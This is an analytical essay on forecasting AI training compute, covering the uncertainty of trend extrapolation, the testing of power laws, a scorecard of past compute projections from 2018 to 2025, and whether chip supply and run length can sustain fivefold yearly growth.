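If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, it will reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030. The 90% prediction interval runs from about 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, a nearly 1,000-fold range. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate, 4 to 6 times a year, would give a range of only 5 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is less than eightfold.

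The scatter of 0.3 is an assumption, but data on record-setting models allow a rough check. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for five of them, from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Over the whole period, compute grew by an average of 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 4.2.

| Step | Years | Growth (orders of magnitude) | Expected at the average rate | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
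| GPT-3 to PaLM | 1.92 | 0.91 | 1.19 | −0.28 |
| PaLM to GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.57 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4 to Grok 3 | 1.92 | 1.34 | 1.19 | +0.15 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.22 |

In a random walk, the variance of a surprise is proportional to the length of the step. Dividing each squared surprise by the length of its step in years, adding up the results and dividing the sum by three (one less than the number of steps) gives 0.10. The square root, 0.32, is the estimated yearly scatter.

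The agreement with 0.3 is encouraging but weak evidence. With only four steps, the 90% interval for the scatter runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The list skips some record-setting models, and errors in the compute estimates inflate the surprises. Unlike a random walk, a series of records can also never fall.

Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are less predictable, which gives another way to estimate the scatter. At growth of 4.17 times a year, their straight-line fit of that relation gives a scatter of 0.48 orders of magnitude, and their fit to logarithms gives 0.28. Both estimates are also extrapolations, because that growth rate is well beyond the fastest technology in the data.

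| Yearly scatter | Basis | Typical miss after five years | Equivalent in time, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Record-setting models, low end | 4 times | 0.9 years |
| 0.3 | Record-setting models, central estimate; price record, logarithmic fit | 8 times | 1.3 years |
| 0.5 | Price record, straight-line fit | 33 times | 2.2 years |
| 0.9 | Record-setting models, high end | 530 times | 3.9 years |

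The misses look large in FLOP but modest in years because compute grows so fast. An error of a year or two may be tolerable for someone who only wants to know roughly when the largest run will pass some size.

These figures leave out two corrections that Farmer and Lafond found necessary. If the forecaster has to estimate the scatter from the same six changes, the 90% range around the central forecast widens from a factor of 31 either way to a factor of 68. If surprises also carry over from one year to the next as strongly as in the price data, the standard error rises from 0.91 orders of magnitude to 1.17, which is a factor of 15.

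The same arithmetic shows that the price record covers only a small part of the forecast. If chip speed behaves like a cost that improves at the same rate, the straight-line relation gives it a yearly scatter of 0.12 orders of magnitude, so its typical miss after five years is a factor of 2.3. If the factors vary independently and the total scatter is 0.3, chip speed contributes about a sixth of the variance. The rest comes from how many chips developers use and how long they run them, and the hindcasts didn't test either.

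If budgets for the largest run stopped growing and compute grew by a factor of only 1.49 a year, compute would be 2.6 orders of magnitude below the central forecast after five years. That is 2.9 standard errors, so the formula gives growth that slow a chance of about 1 in 500. That estimate is too unreliable to plan around because it assumes that the next five years will be about as variable as the last six, which were an investment boom.

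### Equations that travel

Borrowing a mathematical form from another field is normal in science, and philosophers have studied when it is justified. Paul Humphreys called a form used in many fields a computational template. *Model templates* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2023) summarises his examples, including the Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events occur, and the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall together. Scientists reuse a small number of templates mainly because they can solve them. Humphreys approved of this, since science would be far harder if every phenomenon needed its own mathematics.

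In his account, a template isn't yet a model of anything. A scientist has to add construction assumptions, which state what the system consists of and what the model ignores, and a correction set, which indicates how to adjust the model when data disagree with it. Exponential growth makes a simple example:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = gC$$

Under the equation, a quantity grows in proportion to its present size. For bacteria with plenty of food, this follows from assuming that every cell divides at the same average rate, so twice as many cells produce twice as many new ones. For AI compute, the matching assumption would be that a developer whose last training run was twice as large will add twice as much compute to its next one. That might hold as long as better models bring in proportionally more revenue or investment. But this assumption is about companies and their investors, so the history of transistors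 is not evidence for it.

An equation used in one field can also be justified independently in another. Richard Goodwin's economic model uses the Lotka-Volterra equations from biology, but Humphreys held that its assumptions are justified independently, so it doesn't need support from the biology. He contrasted this with "off-the-shelf" models, which scientists justify by analogy with earlier successes in similar-looking systems. A compute forecast that relies on Moore's law is an off-the-shelf model.

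Humphreys didn't pursue those cases, but Bradley and Thébault, as cited by Knuuttila and Loettgers, argue that a model moved to a new field requires "re-sanctioning", or fresh justification there. The hindcasts provide that justification for unit costs, but AI compute would need its own.

Knuuttila and Loettgers add that a "model template" combines mathematics with a general picture of the kind of system it fits. This picture guides scientists in deciding where to use the template next. Moore's law comes with a picture of engineers steadily improving a technology. Applying that picture to training compute makes buying more hardware look like technical progress.

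### When researchers checked the power laws

Power laws are a well-documented example of a mathematical form that researchers applied widely before anyone tested it properly. A quantity follows a power law if the probability of a value *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *α* is a constant. Small values are then common, and enormous ones are rare but not negligible, as with city populations. A power law makes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, so researchers who found a roughly straight line often announced a power law. They did this for earthquakes, wealth, power cuts, links between web pages and much else.

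*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) shows that a straight line on a log-log plot is necessary but not sufficient for a power law. Samples of 100 values from each of three distributions all looked roughly straight, though only one of the distributions was a power law.

The usual way of measuring the slope, fitting a least-squares line to a histogram, was also inaccurate. When they tested it on 10,000 values generated from a power law with *α* = 2.5, the estimates fell between 1.2 and 1.5. Fitting a line to the cumulative distribution gave closer estimates, but the standard errors were far too small. One version gave 2.4869 with a standard error of 0.0003, which put the true value more than 40 standard errors away. Maximum likelihood, which picks the *α* that makes the data most probable, gave 2.50 with a standard error of 0.02.

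Clauset and colleagues then proposed a test in three steps:

1. Estimate *α* by maximum likelihood, along with the smallest value above which the power law applies.
2. Generate a large number of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one afresh, and count how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data lie from theirs. If 10% or fewer do, reject the power law.
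3. Compare the power law with rivals, such as the exponential and the log-normal distribution, and check whether any difference in fit is larger than chance would produce.

They applied the test to 24 data sets that earlier researchers had claimed or conjectured to follow power laws. It ruled out the power law for seven, including earthquake intensities and the fortunes of the richest Americans. The other 17 passed the second step, but for most of them at least one rival remained plausible. The power law was truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text.

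Careful methods still leave room for choice. Newman had analysed 11 of the same phenomena in 2005, but the two studies' fits were inconsistent. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares the studies and finds that they handled fitting ranges and estimation differently. Part of the inconsistency comes from systems of limited size, where the size limits the largest events and the line bends at the end.

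The counts are no evidence about AI compute, because a power law describes how sizes are distributed, not how something grows over time. The testing procedure is more useful because it involves checking whether the data could have ruled out a wrong curve. Clauset and colleagues found that their test couldn't reliably reject the wrong distributions in their example with 100 values or fewer, and they warn against concluding much when a small sample passes.

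Compute data similarly make it hard to distinguish exponential growth from an S-shaped curve, which is almost exactly exponential early on. When compute has reached 10% of its ceiling, the S-shaped curve is only 0.05 orders of magnitude below the exponential. At half the ceiling, the gap is a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is the size of one ordinary year's surprise in the record-setting models. Compute could therefore be one doubling away from its permanent limit, and the record of past training runs would still look like steady exponential growth.

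### Extrapolation as a baseline

A forecaster who accepts all of these objections can still extrapolate by making a weaker claim. Farmer and Lafond describe their own method as a simple benchmark for judging other forecasts, and don't claim it is the most accurate possible. Similarly, a forecaster can use "compute will keep growing about fivefold a year" as a starting point until someone with better information improves on it, without assuming that the trend follows a law.

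Wright's law, the main rival formula for costs, tends to fail when Moore's law does. Lafond and colleagues compared the two on the same technologies and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Switching formulas therefore does little to protect against forecast errors, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

Expert judgement about AI also has problems. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. They also describe a survey in which researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The questions differ, but it is hard to see how a consistent view of AI could put 69 years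 between them. Experts may well do better on narrower questions, such as how many chips a company will install next year.

A sceptic who rejects the trend should also give an expected growth rate, because a stated baseline at least lets people find out who was wrong. "It can't go on like this" could mean growth by a factor of 4 a year or 1.5, and over five years those rates produce results that differ by a factor of about 135.

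The defence works, but it doesn't restore the support that the comparison with Moore's law seemed to offer. A baseline is worth using if it predicts better than the available alternatives, which depends on its track record on AI compute. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as "High" in a table of signals about AI timelines, but they explain in a note under the table that the ratings concern how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts any specific timeline.

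## How earlier projections of AI compute turned out

Forecasters have published projections of AI training compute since 2018, and some are now old enough to score. Few included a number, a date and a range, so scoring them sometimes requires finishing the forecaster's calculation. The actual compute used is also uncertain, since GPT-4's figure comes from a leak and Grok 4's from guesses about how far xAI had scaled up.

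### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI, in *AI and compute* (2018), estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of about 11.5 times a year. OpenAI counted in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest model on its chart was AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days according to Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. That is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, and extending the trend that far gives

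$$1.6 \times 10^{23} \times 2^{65/3.4} \approx 9 \times 10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the projection was about 4,400 times too high. The projected trend reaches that amount of compute in October 2019, about three and a half years too early.

OpenAI wrote that past trends couldn't show how long the growth in AI compute would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident of it ending in the short term. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, made a stronger prediction. Carey quotes him telling a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware.

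The table extends AlphaGo Zero's compute to March 2023 at four different rates.

| Rule | Forecast (FLOP) | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI's fit) | 9 × 10²⁸ | 4,400 times too high |
| Doubling every 5.7 months (fit to data up to 2022) | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 21 times too high |
| Doubling every two years (Moore's law) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 20 times too low |
| No growth | 1.6 × 10²³ | 130 times too low |

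On these numbers, assuming no growth at all would have been more accurate than the AI trend, and assuming growth at the rate of Moore's law would have been much more accurate. But this ranking depends on starting from AlphaGo Zero, whose compute Epoch AI now puts at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the projection starts instead from Google's neural translation system of September 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days, OpenAI's trend is 2,600 times too high and the no-growth assumption is 3,100 times too low. OpenAI's figure for the translation system includes a guessed multiplier of about 32. Without the multiplier, the trend is about 80 times too high and more accurate than either alternative. The trend is far too high from all three starting points, but whether it was less accurate than assuming no growth depends on one or two doubtful estimates.

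### What misled the fit

Most of the growth that OpenAI measured came from using more chips. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards. Until 2014, most results on OpenAI's chart used one to eight chips, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. New methods then let researchers split one training run across many more chips. A laboratory can go from two graphics cards to a roomful on an ordinary research budget, but the same proportional increase from there costs far more. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars, so a thousand times as much hardware at the same prices would have cost billions.

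The series was also short, and its last point was unusually high. In the table, replacing the 3.4-month rate with the 5.7-month rate reduces the miss from 4,400-fold to 21-fold, so the growth rate accounts for a factor of about 200. Much of the remaining 21-fold miss probably comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of its time, based on the figures then available. OpenAI allowed for measurement error of a factor of two or three, which is small compared with either effect.

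A wider range would not have helped the forecast much. With five years of data and a yearly scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a standard error of 1.0 order of magnitude at this horizon, but the forecast missed by 3.6 orders of magnitude. With a scatter of 0.5, the outcome is still 2.2 standard errors from the forecast. The formula assumes that growth will keep varying around the same average, but in this case the average changed.

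Growth slowed almost as soon as OpenAI published the trend. In the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, the record for training compute less than doubled, although the trend implied nine doublings. For a while people could still argue that the trend was continuing, because outsiders' estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system, ranged from 6 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest would have put it close to the trend line. That estimate was based on the assumption that each of 600 competing agents used its own set of chips for the full 14 days of training, which was probably a misreading of DeepMind's announcement.

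### When the money would run out

Carey had doubted the trend within two months of OpenAI's post, on grounds of cost. He took $10 million as the price of AlphaGo Zero. Compute was growing about tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he had the cost of the largest run rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He inverted a number along the way. The correct figures are 1.05 and 1.28 years, which changes little.)

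He supposed that a company could spend at most about $20 billion on one training run, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year, and that the US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would then be unable to keep up with the trend after 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the government after 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised chips could add 3 or 4 years, giving his outer limit of ten years.

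Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and he warned that it might end before the money ran out. Developers did stop scaling at that pace long before money forced them to. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million in 2025, about a fortieth of his spending limit for a company. His calculation therefore gave a sound upper bound but almost no information about when growth would slow.

He also calculated when the trend would reach certain amounts of compute. One was the amount needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, which he estimated at about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have reached that amount by about the start of 2022. Grok 4's training compute came close to it in July 2025.

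### The slowdown that people saw in 2022

The fast trend had clearly ended by January 2022. Lohn and Musser (2022) noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular. OpenAI had already reported 300,000-fold growth up to late 2017, so the record had risen little since then.

Lohn and Musser, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that growth at OpenAI's rate could not continue for long because of the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips and engineering difficulties. They wrote in their executive summary that the slowdown "may have already begun".

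They were right about the 3.4-month doubling, which has not returned, but wrong if read as predicting that compute would grow slowly from then on. Compute doubled about every 33 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4 it grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, doubling in less than six months. The slowdown was therefore closer to its end than its beginning when they were made. If Epoch AI's new figure for AlphaGo Zero is correct, part of the slowdown never happened.

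CSET's follow-up, *Scaling AI*, repeated the diagnosis and added that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Later counts are evidence against a slowdown. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) report four notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 and about 30 publicly available ones by April 2025.

### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

Also in 2022, Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest model for decades ahead, with ranges. It began with the growth rate since 2010, a doubling about every six months, and assumed that growth would eventually fall back toward the older pace of about one doubling every 20 months. The date of that change was uncertain, so Epoch adapted Carey's affordability argument to the slower growth rate and drew dates from three scenarios. It gave 75% weight to the most cautious one, in which the fast trend could last about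 eight more years. The growth rate *g* at time *t* was a blend of the fast rate and the slow one:

$$g(t) = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w(t)} \times g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w(t)}, \qquad w(t) = e^{-(t-2022)^2 / 2(R-2022)^2}$$

where *R* is the reversion date. The weight *w* starts at 1 in 2022 and declines smoothly. With *R* at 2030, it is still 0.93 in 2025, so the early years of the projection are close to a plain extrapolation. Epoch simulated 10,000 paths.

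| Year | Low (FLOP) | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.0 × 10²⁹ |

Epoch's projection in the first row was right at the start of 2025 but too low by February. The largest known training run at the start of the year was Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well within the projected range. In February xAI released Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the top of the range. The formula counts years from 2022, so the start of 2025 is the more natural date for judging the projection.

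The range was too narrow in any case. It covered uncertainty about the growth rates and the reversion date, but not the scatter of individual models around the trend, so it resembled a confidence interval more than a prediction interval. Apart from sampling error in the fitted rate, the simulation also did not allow growth to be faster than it had been since 2010, so the upper limit for 2025 was only 1.7 times the central figure. Grok 3 would have been an unremarkable 1.2 standard errors above the centre under a random walk with a yearly scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude, six past changes and a three-year horizon.

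The range in the 2030 row may also be too low. Grok 4's training compute nearly reached the bottom of that range in mid-2025. If training compute grew fivefold a year from that level, it would reach 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030, more than double the top of the range.

Epoch called these figures "projections, not predictions", so it's a little unfair to score them as forecasts. Epoch said it doubted them because Moore's law might break down, which would have made them too high, but so far they have been too low.

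### A forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had proven forecasting records, and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects. One question was about the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar compared the answers with the inputs to Cotra's model and reports that one team's median for 2024 was $25 million.

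The failure of OpenAI's trend influenced the forecasters' stated reasoning. One team observed that an experiment on that trend would have cost $0.2 to $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. It concluded that costs had leveled off and would be about the same in 2024. The team also cited an AI Impacts note whose arithmetic matches Carey's. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which is beyond the budget of even the biggest companies. Other forecasters thought that training costs had stalled at around $10 million, that technology companies were cutting spending, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. One wrote that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

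GPT-4 appeared four and a half months after the forecasts closed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its exact size, but it took about 35 times as much compute as Chinchilla. The leaked figures of 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days imply 54 to 60 million chip-hours. The team's 2024 figure of $25 million would cover that only at 42 to 46 cents an hour. Cotra had priced the older and slower V100 at about $1 an hour, or 33 to 50 cents with large-company discounts. So GPT-4 alone probably cost at least as much as the team's 2024 figure. Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4.

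In 2023, Hadshar checked the tournament's forecasts against Epoch AI's estimates of hardware prices and training costs. Some of the forecasts were already inaccurate, although they came two years after Cotra's and did not extend as far into the future.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, many participants based their forecasts of the price of computing on an outdated Wikipedia article linked from the question, and five of the eight forecasters on one team used faulty data. As a result, they predicted higher prices for 2024 than those already available when they wrote. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

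### Epoch AI's 4 to 5 times a year

In May 2024, Epoch AI checked its growth rate against Gemini Ultra as well as GPT-4, for which the projection came close. The projection for December 2023 was 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵, but both models were already in the data. With the pre-GPT-3 rates of 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, the range becomes 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which still includes Gemini Ultra but is wide enough to include nearly any model Google might plausibly have built.

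When Epoch AI published its growth rate for AI compute, it also wrote that the rate was likely to hold in the near future, which allowed a proper test against later models. Epoch gave no dated figures, but readers could have calculated them by applying the rate to the compute used for Gemini Ultra, the largest model then known.

| Date | Forecast at 4 to 5 times a year (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) |
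|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.0 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |
| February 2025 | 2.5 to 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) |
| July 2025 | 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| September 2026 | 2.3 to 4.2 × 10²⁷ | Perhaps 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra) |

This is the best result any projection of training compute has had so far. Its growth rate came entirely from earlier data, and 14 months after publication the largest training run was as large as projected. A forecast of no growth would have been too low by a factor of ten.

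But in December 2024 the forecast was four to five times too high. Two months later it was too low, and on the rough estimate for Astra it has since become two to seven times too high. The compute record stays the same for a year or more and then jumps, while the trend rises every day, so even a forecast with exactly the right growth rate will look wrong most of the time. The result therefore depends on the date of the check. A fair test would average the errors over several dates fixed in advance, but nobody did this.

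### Counting models above a threshold

Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which has led forecasters to predict how many models will exceed these thresholds. These counts depend on more than the largest training run, so no single company can determine them.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published in May 2025, assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year and that other models are distributed below it as they have been since 2010. It then counts the models above each compute threshold. Its central projection was 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For 2027, it projected about 10 models if investment stalled and about 80 if it boomed.

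Epoch backtested the method by cutting off its data at 2022 and at 2019 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of 5 models with the 2022 cutoff and 8.5 with the 2019 cutoff. The tests cover only part of the method, because Epoch extended the compute trend without the investment assumptions that drive the real projection.

Kumar and Manning had made a rival forecast a month earlier. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 40% of it to training in the first two years, and divided that among models of different sizes. Their median forecast was 7 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025 (90% prediction interval 3 to 11) and 24 by the end of 2026 (12 to 38). They knew of two such models at the time.

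In a test of the method on 2020 to 2023, all 24 actual counts fell inside the 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence of the method's reliability than it seems. With 24 independent intervals, two or three misses would be normal. Four of the 24 were forecasts of zero for sizes that nobody had yet reached, and the model's settings came from data for 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years.

Epoch AI's published estimates put at least four models above 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2025: Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and, according to the newer of two estimates, GPT-4.5. Astra is very probably another. Four is within Kumar and Manning's interval for 2025 but well below Epoch's central figure of 10. The true number is likely higher than four, since several leading models have no compute estimate.

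The 2027 projection will be hard to score even when the date arrives, because Epoch defined it as a count of publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. If developers train 30 models that would otherwise qualify but publish details of only 12, the projection will be wrong by Epoch's definition even though it correctly predicted how many were trained.

### The record so far

| Projection | Data | Forecast and range | Outcome |
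|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | 15 models, 2012 to 2017 | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023, if extended; no range | 2.1 × 10²⁵; about 4,400 times too high |
| Carey, July 2018 | OpenAI's trend and hardware prices | Trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years at most | Ended almost at once |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | OpenAI's trend and later models | Slowdown soon or already under way | Old pace never returned, but growth sped up again |
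| Epoch AI, 2022 | Over 100 models since 1952 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | Inside in January, over three times too low from February |
| Tournament team, October 2022 | Past costs and participants' research | $25 million for the largest run by end of 2024 | Probably too low by March 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | 333 models, 2010 to 2024 | 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, if extended | 5.0 × 10²⁶; inside |
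| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | 296 models, 2017 to 2023 | 3 to 11 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by end of 2025 | At least 4; probably inside |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Notable models since 2010 | About 30 above 10²⁶ FLOP by start of 2027 (scenarios 10 and 80) | Open; at least 4 by September 2025 |

Some projections were too high and others too low, and the direction of the error seems to depend on how fast compute had recently been growing. The forecast made after five years of very rapid growth was far too high, and those made after the slow years around 2019 tended to be too low. The evidence covers only one period of each, too little to establish a general rule.

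The eight rows also provide much less evidence than eight separate trials would, because four training runs (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4) decide most of the outcomes, and two of those are xAI's. If xAI had trained its models a year later, Epoch's 2022 range would look better and its 2024 rate would look worse. Epoch also supplies most of the outcome data and, from 2022 on, most of the data behind the forecasts, so a mistake in its database could make a forecast and its result agree.

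If the table counted as three independent tests and the method had passed all three, the method could still fail more often than it works. A method with a true success rate of *p* has a *p*³ chance of passing three times in a row, which is above 5% for any *p* above 37%. Ruling out every success rate below 90% by the same 5% standard would take 29 passes in a row, or 87 years of three-year forecasts that don't overlap.

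## Checking whether compute growth can continue

Nobody making a forecast now can wait 87 years for test results. A forecaster can check sooner whether anyone is likely to supply the chips, electricity and money that the trend requires. The check starts from an identity:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{world chip capacity} \times \text{share used by the run} \times \text{length of the run} \times \text{utilisation}$$

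For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the growth factors on the right must multiply to five. Utilisation is already 30 to 50%, so it could double or triple once but can't keep growing every year. The calculations below hold it constant.

### The longest run worth doing

A longer training run gets more compute out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Its estimate is based on 38 language models that were in the top 5 by training compute at release. It expects this growth to reach an economic limit when runs last about nine months.

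Suppose a developer wants a model to be ready on a certain date and is choosing when to start training. An earlier start allows a longer run, but it commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. If *h* and *s* are the yearly logarithmic rates at which chips per dollar and algorithms improve, the effective compute of a run lasting *L* years is proportional to

$$L\,e^{-(h+s)L}$$

This is largest when *L* = 1/(*h* + *s*). Epoch estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times a year, so the best length in months is

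$$\frac{12}{\ln 1.35 + \ln 3} = \frac{12}{0.30 + 1.10} \approx 8.6$$

A developer who trained for longer than that would end up with a worse model than one who started later and finished on the same day.

The limit on training run length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, which is poorly known. If they improve twofold a year, the limit is 12 months, and if they improve sixfold, it is less than 6 months. Epoch's 90% interval for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training runs will reach the limit in May 2027, but the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so they may have reached it already.

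The calculation also assumes that developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. If they couldn't, they would have another reason to wait before starting, because next year's budget will buy more chips. With the cost of the largest run rising 2.8 times a year, the limit on run length would fall to about five months. But a developer who could also adopt better algorithms partway through would have less reason to keep runs short.

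If the trend held, a frontier training run finishing in September 2026 would have lasted about seven months. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra's run took 90 to 120 days, but gives no source. If that is right, OpenAI stopped well short of the limit, and run length may stop growing for reasons that the calculation leaves out. However, this is weak evidence because it covers only one model and the figure is unsourced.

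### How fast new chips arrive

Epoch AI measures the supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents. It adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips and divides the total by the speed of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

The world's installed capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average includes an exceptional year in which companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. In the quarterly figures behind the average, chip makers' sales rose nearly sixfold, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later. Since 2024, the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year.

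If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed stock soon grows at the same rate. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, they add 33 million in 2026, and the stock grows 2.7 times. In 2027 they add 83 million, and the stock grows 2.6 times. This may already be happening, since a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the previous year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times.

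Sales may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which did not yet appear in the company's reported sales in July 2026. But the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The table combines these rates, using growth of 1.5 times a year for run length. This is close to the estimates of 1.53 for the top 10 models since 2018 and 1.4 for the top 5 language models since 2020.

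| Chip capacity grows | Run length grows | Training compute grows, if the run's share is constant | Share must grow, to keep fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year | 1.5 times a year | 5.0 times a year | Not at all |
| 3.3 | Not at all | 3.3 | 1.5 times a year |
| 2.5 | 1.5 times a year | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | Not at all | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In the top row, which covers the recent past, training compute grew fivefold a year. Dividing by 1.5 for longer runs leaves 3.3 for hardware, which seems to match the growth of the installed stock. In the bottom row, runs have stopped getting longer and the stock grows only as fast as sales. Training compute can then keep growing fivefold a year only if the largest run doubles its share of the world's chips every year. If the share stays constant and the slowdown begins in May 2027, the illustrative 10³⁰ FLOP run moves from spring 2030 to mid-2032.

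The perfect balance is partly a coincidence, because the estimates cover different periods. The fivefold rate is measured from 2020, while the 3.3-fold rate for chips is measured from 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI finds that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown only 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The largest runs' share of that computing power has grown about 1.5-fold a year throughout that period.

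Data on individual machines also don't fully explain the growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, reports that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for longer training runs gives 3.5, well short of the factor of five by which training compute grew. The gap could come from training across several sites, better utilisation or simply different samples. The accounting can therefore show that a slowdown is likely without new sources of growth, but it can't date the slowdown to within a year.

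### Taking a larger share

At the end of 2025, the largest single data centre held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. If the largest run filled that data centre and its share then doubled every year, it would need 24% of the world's chips by the end of 2028 and 47% a year later. Actual runs start from a smaller share. If Astra's 100,000 or so chips were of the type assumed earlier, they amounted to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world's capacity at the start of 2026. The largest run's share could therefore double every year for several years before chips ran out.

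If the compute used for final training runs grew faster than a company's total supply, the extra chips would first have to come from the company's other work. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development. In 2024, final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research spending. If they took the same share of its research compute in 2025, they used about 5% of the company's total. Doubling that share three times would bring it to 40%, and OpenAI would then have to cut back on experiments or on serving customers, whose payments help buy the next chips.

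Developers can also take chips from the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. The total was probably still less than half with xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose posts for social media feeds.

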